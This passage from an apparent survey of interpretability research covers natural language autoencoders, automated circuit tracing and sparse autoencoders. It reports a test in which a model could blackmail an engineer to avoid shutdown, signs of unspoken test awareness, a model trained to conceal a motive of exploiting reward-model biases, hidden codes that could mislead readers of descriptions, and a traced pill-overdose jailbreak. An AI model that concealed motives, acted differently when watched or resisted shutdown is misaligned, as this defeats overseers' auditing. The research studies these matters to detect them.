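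### Unspoken signs of being tested

Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, have recognized safety tests. Such models sometimes state their suspicions, but they could also suspect a test without writing it down. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

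To measure this more broadly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the NLA on them. A language model graded each description for signs that the subject model recognized an evaluation, and they flagged a transcript if at least one of its descriptions was graded positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

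This rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never openly mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

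Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, even rare false positives could add up. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39% of transcripts. To check for this, the researchers applied the rule to 50 transcripts of real coding sessions. It flagged only two, both about designing evaluations. False positives seem rare on that kind of text, though they could be more common on exam questions.

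Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers used three manipulations that should change that belief:

1. They compared evaluations with real use. The descriptions showed more signs of awareness on evaluations.
2. They added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, which they had computed from a prompt telling the model it was undergoing testing. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it increased the signs and subtracting it reduced them.
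3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The signs became less frequent or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that it is calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would probably have raised the scores. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than contained open statements of suspicion. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to those statements often showed no sign of awareness. An NLA result that shows no awareness is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't recognize a test.

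Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the manipulations just as a belief about being tested would. Some of the flagged descriptions fit this reading. One mentions "a complex GPQA-style question", which shows that the model connected the question with a well-known science benchmark. This finding is useful, but weaker than finding that the model has an unspoken belief that someone is testing it.

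### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, so that researchers could practise finding it. The training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. The study listed 52 practices that these systems supposedly reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Further training taught the model to follow 47 of them and to conceal why.

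Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an auditing agent from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could always talk to the model it was auditing, and different versions of the experiment also gave it an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. It succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models, so finding the habits alone was not enough. They trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents.

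The agent won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA but no training data. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE could show features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

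This is the best evidence so far that a describer can find something other tools miss, although more than four in five audits failed. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it favours tools of this kind.

Caution is also warranted because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model and may have absorbed the invented study into its own weights. It could then have mentioned the study without finding any sign of it in the activations, much as the Qwen3 oracle revealed censored facts without receiving any activations. But the successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't produce terms about reward models. The layer shouldn't have mattered so much if the verbalizer had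 only been repeating its own knowledge.

The same result is a problem for auditors, because the researchers usually chose the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. An auditor who used only that layer would have seen many of the habits but missed the motive behind them. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. When the agent could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, it usually found those documents quickly and gained nothing from the NLA.

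Success with planted secrets hasn't carried over to explaining ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from models that hadn't been trained to misbehave, and identified their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

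An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. They stated an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change a behaviour.

### Right theme, wrong details

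NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but wrongly stated that the text mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were still usually related to the text.

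The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any one claim was true.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic trained its NLAs further, although it should have fallen if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. They also found that in four of the open-model NLAs Anthropic released, the source text contradicted or failed to support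 76% to 93% of the claims.

The "unsupported" category is broad and may include reasonable guesses about what comes next, but many of the claims in it were plainly wrong. For example, one text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but contained the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Descriptions with such errors can still be informative. A language model that read only the released NLAs' descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

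The reconstructor can use false claims because it learns alongside the verbalizer. If the verbalizer tends to invent an English name whenever a text gives someone's real name, the reconstructor can learn that an invented name indicates a real one in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested an extreme case by warm-starting an NLA on deliberately implausible statements. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as normal NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible after training. In normal NLAs, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%.

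*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims from one of the released NLAs by replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a clear effect on the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, since the test also missed much information known to be in the activations. But reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when the content words were masked, so it seems to depend much more on the gist of a description than on its details.

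These results explain how FVE can be high even when descriptions contain so many errors. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a state and explaining it. A description might include the claims that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If mentioning "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the FVE.

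Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model read an NLA's description of an activation from a conversation, then had to rank a true account of the conversation above false ones that changed one or two details. On a scale where 0 is the score with a mismatched description and 100% is perfect, the model scored 12% with the Qwen descriptions and about 25% with the Gemma ones. With the transcript, it scored between 92% and 100%. Readers of the Qwen descriptions scored much higher, 58% to 74%, when they only had to identify which conversation an account was about.

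### Hidden codes and worse prose

A verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that people can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the reconstructor relied on a code based on exact words or their order, these changes should have badly damaged the reconstruction. But they caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences did more damage, but that also removes ordinary information.

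These tests would probably miss a code that relies on the meaning of words. If the verbalizer always wrote "king" when the activation represented a queen, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap. Translating the text into French would preserve the swap, so the reconstruction would still be good, but a person reading the text would be misled. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent swap of this kind.

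Dingeto found such codes in small artificial settings where the truth about every activation was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output, much of this dependence disappeared, but the true claims remained useful. Denamganaï ran the same kind of check on the released NLAs and found signs of private conventions in Gemma's but not in Qwen's. Private conventions didn't explain why both NLAs did so badly at separating true accounts from false ones. For now, ordinary confabulation seems to be a bigger problem than hidden codes.

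Writing quality also declined steadily during Anthropic's training, which isn't surprising, because nothing in the reward favours good writing. Informal tests suggest that removing the logarithm from the verbalizer's reward produces better prose at the same FVE.

### Attempts to improve the method

Lek and colleagues argue that the reward itself is partly to blame, because it can ignore useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the two remaining directions average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than before. The best possible loss is

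2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the description, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the copy could have come from either east or north, the description "east or west" earns a reward because it rules out north. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of confabulation and bad writing. It still doesn't reward truth directly, so an unsupported claim can earn a reward if it helps the reconstructor.

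A more practical problem is that NLAs need a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The trained NLA then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging activations over stretches of text so that one description could cover many tokens. Averaging helped reveal when Qwen3-8B had made up a fact, because signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of a response.

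Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier tokens. This improved results on several tests, including one for finding secret words that were easier to detect in early layers. To reduce false claims, they had Claude Opus 4.8 reward claims it could verify from the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mostly by becoming vague. Using it only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere.

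One test gives some evidence that NLAs do more than recover the text. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blog author's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. The advantage may be small for stronger models, since Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

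The improvements didn't help determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results suggest otherwise, at least for two other models. In those models, a simple probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

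Longer training isn't a reliable fix either. Scores on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at revealing a text's historical period or a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. As with Transluce's concept decoder, a better score on the training objective didn't always mean more useful text.

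## Circuits traced and labelled by machines

A natural language autoencoder's description may include a clue in the prompt and the answer that followed without connecting the two. Circuits consist of such connections, but until recently someone had to spend hours sorting and naming the parts. Software can now trace a circuit, group its parts and use a language model to label each group.

### Tracing through plain neurons

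Researchers who trace circuits with software have usually built them from SAE or transcoder features, because they expected a circuit of neurons to be far too large. Arora and colleagues thought earlier tests had put neurons at a disadvantage by using an MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together, and by measuring importance with a noisy method.

The team's main test used Llama-3.1 8B and sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Each neuron gets the score

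(v − v′) × g,

where v is its activation on the first text and v′ its activation on the second. The gradient g measures how much the preference for "are" changes when the activation rises slightly. If the activations are 5 and 2, and each extra unit adds 0.1 to the preference, the neuron scores 0.3.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a model may respond differently to large ones. Researchers usually address this by averaging the gradient over several points between v′ and v. Arora and colleagues instead froze each nonlinear step at the value it takes on the text, so that one backward pass through the model is enough. They also corrected for double counting. A neuron's output in Llama is essentially a product of two numbers, and the gradient method credits each number with the full product. If the numbers are 3 and 4, each is credited with 12, which makes 24 in total, so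 the researchers halved the credit.

Circuits were tested by keeping the highest-scoring neurons and replacing the activations of all the others with averages. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and disabling only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made from MLP outputs were about 100 times larger. SAE features did about as well as neurons, although the SAE circuits could also include an error term for whatever the SAE failed to capture.

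So on this task, an SAE adds work without making the circuit smaller. But verb agreement is one of the simplest things a language model does, and a circuit includes the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. Among 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the preference. The method also freezes the attention weights, so, like Anthropic's original graphs, it doesn't explain how the model computes them.

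The team then traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. The software found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic's researchers had found the same groups in a different model, using transcoder features. Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed Llama's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

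This is good evidence that the model does use the two-step route through Texas. However, the simplified diagram depended on people leaving out more than 200 of the neurons the software had found.

### Turning neurons into labelled groups

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that also automates the sorting and naming, without relying on the texts that activate each neuron most. Those texts are most useful when nearby words explain the neuron's activity. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain it only in the first three layers.

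ADAG therefore gives each neuron an *attribution profile* for every prompt. The profile records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens. On the Dallas prompt, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas", then raise the score of "Austin" and lower that of "Oklahoma".

The software compares every pair of neurons. Let a be the similarity of their input profiles and b the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is

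2ab / (a + b).

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" (a = 0.9), but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it (b = 0). This formula gives 0, which keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from those that suppress it. An ordinary average would give 0.45 and might put them in the same group. ADAG averages these similarities over many prompts, and a standard clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, though people still choose how many.

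Each group then gets two descriptions, one of the tokens that drive it and one of the outputs it promotes. A describer writes up to 20 versions of each, and a simulator picks the best by predicting the profile from each version. Another language model condenses the two chosen descriptions into a label of a few words.

The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had assembled by hand. The average simulator scores for input descriptions were almost equal, at 0.774 for the describer and 0.779 for the expert. For output descriptions, the describer scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. That gap probably overstates the difference in quality, because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the describer's output descriptions and simulated from them, and the describer kept the best of 20 attempts.

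The full pipeline, with 64 groups, recovered the main steps people had found in the Dallas circuit. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most other groups had little effect on this prompt.

ADAG also seems to have found the source of a mistake. On the version of the question for Georgia, Llama gives "Georgia" a higher probability than the correct answer, "Atlanta". When the researchers switched off a group labelled "state name bias", "Atlanta" became the most likely answer. This is only one example, but hand-built circuits have been especially poor at explaining errors.

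The labels are less reliable than the groups. The longer description of the Texas group includes "hard drinks" among its examples of locations, and another description begins with "mustacheardownloader". One group is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's lists and "state tokens" in another.

The results for addition were less clear. The researchers traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. On 18 + 24, one active group responds to sums near 40 or 140, and another responds to even sums. These look like parts of an addition method, but switching off or doubling any one group never changed the top answer, 42, so this experiment couldn't confirm any of the labels by changing the answer. That could mean Llama combines many overlapping rules of thumb, as earlier work had suggested.

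### When a label points the wrong way

The team's most practical test used a jailbreak that Transluce had found earlier. In it, an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking them all at once. The researchers traced more than 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then changed one group at a time and had Llama answer the original prompt 50 times. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

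| Label of the group | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The results in the top two rows fit their labels well. Removing a safety redirect made the advice much more dangerous, and so did strengthening the response to the word "ridiculous". Some of the altered answers were incoherent, but far too few to explain changes this large.

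Two of the other labels were misleading. Removing the group labelled "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them. Removing the group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made them less common, but it doubled them. Only the intervention exposed the problem, because both labels fit the correlations across the prompt variants. On prompts where the jailbreak often worked, the first group was less influential and the second was somewhat more influential.

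The main benefit of attaching a description to a causal graph is that the description becomes testable. A label such as "responds to requests about pills" then comes with a list of the tokens that drive the group and the outputs it affects, so a reader can predict what should happen when someone switches the group off. If something else happens, the label or the graph is wrong. The graph also needs labels, and Arora and colleagues argue that even a perfect reverse-engineering method would need language models to write them.

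### Letting a language model annotate the graph

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a much simpler method. They made graphs of transcoder features for the small model Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the remaining features in batches, and reviewed the groups to merge duplicates and drop irrelevant ones.

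On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the researchers gave a language model the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and asked which feature belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of roughly similar size. When asked to pick out the texts that activate a group, it was right about 82% of the time for both kinds. Groups that are easy to describe score higher on these tests, but they may not be the ones that best reflect how the model being studied works.

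The researchers also wrote 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a group of features for the middle step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and in the third, the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

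However, GPT-5 mini's input also included the question and the subject model's most likely answers. Its training data almost certainly included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it could look for that step in the graph. Finding a step nobody expects is harder. As a first attempt, the researchers annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten. They found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained groups for rivers although the text hadn't mentioned water. Gemma then wrote about a fork of the Flathead River. The researchers take this as a sign of planning, but "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features might simply be associated with the phrase.

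Such searches are possible because annotation costs only about five cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for a denser one. But the method ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the connections between features, which make the graph causal. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure people had found.

Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* addresses a related weakness, which is that labels based on a large collection of text are often not tested causally. Their method uses a language model to write new prompts related to the original one, then groups features by how they respond to those prompts.

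Other researchers let a language model explore the graph. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that answers questions, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, by following connections through the graph. Unlike an activation oracle, the system needs no training. Instead, the researchers write a prompt for each type of task and supply suitable tools, such as one for steering features.

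They tested it on finding irrelevant features that a probe relies on, recovering the secret word from Taboo models, and jailbreaking a model by changing its internals. It matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph on all three. That is encouraging for a general-purpose system, though the graph may not have added much where the system only matched them. Its answers can also be easier to audit than an activation oracle's, because a person can follow the path it took through the graph.

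### Can an agent work out what a component does?

A language model can do much of the work of annotating a graph by reading descriptions. To test whether language models can also do the experimental work, researchers need circuits whose correct explanations are known but not famous. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such circuits, AgenticInterpBench. It contains 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, with 163 components in their circuits. One transformer, for example, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP in its first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

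The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to observe the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by changing the component. If the test fails, it can try again, up to three times in all. It then describes each component, gives it one of five role tags, and states the task of the whole circuit. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

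| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The role-tag scores overstate the agents' ability, because always choosing the most common tag would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are more informative, and even the best of them is well below what reliable descriptions would score.

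The stronger models rarely failed because of a bad proposal. On a sample of 17 components, people found that nearly all of the models' proposals followed from the models' observations. The agents had more trouble testing the proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were often incomplete.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with no fixed procedure to follow. It identified the task as often as their own agent did with the same Claude model. But it changed a component to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has studied the circuit.

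The ranking changed on a real model, Llama-3 8B. The researchers used a published circuit of ten components that adds three numbers. Some of these components look important but have little causal effect. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had the best description scores on the benchmark, got seven wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it.

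### What people still decide

In all these tests, people chose the behaviour to explain, and even in the Wikipedia search they wrote the criteria for an interesting graph. The choice of behaviour also affects the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure averages scores over a set of prompts and returns one circuit, which assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. If the model uses two methods, the average may describe neither.

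People also choose what to compare the model's activity with. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all nouns, with an activation of 5 on both "parents" and "parent". Its score is (5 − 5) × g = 0 when compared with the paired sentence, but 5g when compared with zero activation, which could put it near the top of the list. The paired comparison shows why the model predicted "are" rather than "is", while the comparison with zero also counts contributions from what the two sentences have in common. Arora and colleagues found small circuits for verb agreement with either baseline. But a jailbreak has no obvious paired sentence, and different choices of baseline could lead to different explanations.

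Someone also has to judge whether the finished account is right, and comparing it with published human work is only a limited test. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 against human analyses of six circuits. The agent agreed with them fairly well, but no better than a version of Claude that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments. When asked directly, Claude could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory. Claude hadn't relied on memory alone, since heavily scrambling the experimental results made its explanations much worse.

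Some of the human labels were doubtful too. One published analysis labels a head in the small model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent scored against this label would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with it.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a higher score means that heads in the same group are more interchangeable. For the indirect-object circuit, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test can show that heads belong together, but a group could pass it with the wrong label.

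## How much of a model each approach covers

Transluce has described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its descriptions account for only about a third of the variation in the neurons' test activations, and none of them explains why the model gave a particular answer. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small covers much less of its model, with 26 attention heads and no neurons, but it reproduces most of the model's performance on one task.

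"Coverage" can mean at least four things:

- the share of a model's units that have a description
- the share of the variance in its activations that a method can rebuild
- the share of its behaviours that someone can explain
- the share of its computation that words can express at all

Researchers can fairly easily measure the share of units or variance that an approach covers. The shares of a model's behaviours and computations matter more to someone who wants to know whether the model is safe, but any figure for those is a guess because nobody has a complete list of either.

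### The cost of describing every neuron

Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, or 2,293,760 in total. Suppose a researcher needs an hour to study one neuron properly and works 2,000 hours a year. Describing them all would take

2,293,760 / 2,000 ≈ 1,150 person-years.

The hour per neuron is an assumption. Transluce's expert needed 3.6 minutes, which would cut the total to about 69 years, but those descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire. Transluce's pipeline cost 4.6 cents per neuron on the smaller Llama. At that price, describing every neuron in the larger model would cost about $105,000, plus the extra expense of running it.

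Circuit researchers can reply that nobody needs every neuron explained. People want to know why a model gives dangerous advice or acts differently during tests, and a few hundred neurons may be enough to explain one such behaviour. If a useful attribution graph takes about a working day, 1,150 person-years would produce some 287,000 of them. That seems a better use of the time than labelling 2.3 million neurons separately, because a graph shows how neurons combine. Even automated labelling can't practically cover the combinations, because labelling the model's roughly 2.6 trillion pairs of neurons at 4.6 cents each would cost around $120 billion.

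The problem with this reply is that researchers have to notice a behaviour before they can trace it, and the most worrying behaviours may be ones that no test has revealed. Automated descriptions of every neuron, which take little effort to produce, could help by serving as an index. A researcher could search them for something unexpected, then trace a circuit to find out what that neuron does.

There may also be more to trace in larger models. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, but someone who wants to account for everything a model does on a token can't rely on such a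 circuit.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Counting described neurons is useful only if individual neurons are sensible units to describe. Most researchers had stopped believing this because of superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence.

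Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons' "poles" (their positive and negative sides) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. His 2023 project found 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and a different standard, so the two results can't be compared directly.

His case against superposition begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model that supplied the classic examples. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

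In another example, a feature for cars seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and a colleague took this as a sign that the network was storing information about cars there for later neurons to recover. When Cammarata looked again, he found no later neuron that uses the combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, the smallest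 versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. The size experiment is his best evidence, because its result could have contradicted him, but it covers only image models.

For language models, he attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the inputs it responds to were unrelated.

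Shone and Dunlap's findings give him some support. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time. But their test would miss a neuron that serves unrelated functions on different occasions.

In the same news report, Potts said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone might be able to name the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand almost none of what the neurons do together.

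*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several concepts. A network could have no more concepts than dimensions but represent them along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several concepts without any superposition.

Even if a model's neurons aren't in superposition, other parts of the model may be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. In Llama-3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons, but all the layers communicate through a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. She doesn't expect superposition in the neurons, partly because the concepts would interfere with each other too much. If she is right, researchers can study neurons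 directly but still need something like an SAE or a trained describer to read the stream.

### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE can reconstruct nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still lose much of the information in them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to a few very large values that appear in the residual stream at certain tokens, often with little connection to the text. These values can concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

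Let w be that direction's share of the variance. If the SAE misses a fraction m₁ of the variance along this direction and a fraction m₂ of the rest, the total it misses is

w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w was about 0.9989 and the SAE rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so m₁ was close to zero. It missed 33% of everything else. The total is then 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, which gives the SAE a score of 99.96%. (The FVE of a natural language autoencoder is also a share of variance, so it too leaves open which part of the activation the text preserves.)

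In nine models, Delisle and Tan also replaced the real activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. The loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24 per token. For Llama-3.1-8B the rise was 0.089, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token fell by about 9%. For Pythia-6.9B it fell by about 21%. These were fairly small SAEs, and larger ones might do better.

The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. An SAE can rebuild it from many different sets of features, so each training run finds a different set. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from another random starting point. In Qwen-2.5-7B, automatic descriptions of the 100 most important features predicted when those features fire barely better than chance, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59. Descriptions of randomly chosen features had an AUC between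 0.76 and 0.79.

The same problem affects attempts to change behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers tried to switch a verb between singular and plural by copying the values of five top-ranked features from a sentence with a different subject. This never worked at first, but it worked 32% of the time when they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction before choosing the five.

Delisle and Tan partly fixed this problem by training SAEs with the dominant direction removed, then adding it back to the output. For Qwen, this cut the damage to predictions by 44% and reduced the missing share of the remaining variance from 33% to about 22%. The improvement was much smaller in the other models.

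Researchers may need several SAEs at once to trace a circuit through several layers. *ReSAE* (2026) tests a modified SAE on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. When each SAE received the original model's activations, replacing all four layers' activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398 at best. Under this condition, the modified SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did, even though they reconstructed less of the variance. Preserving the predictions is harder in an actual replacement, where errors from one layer pass to the next.

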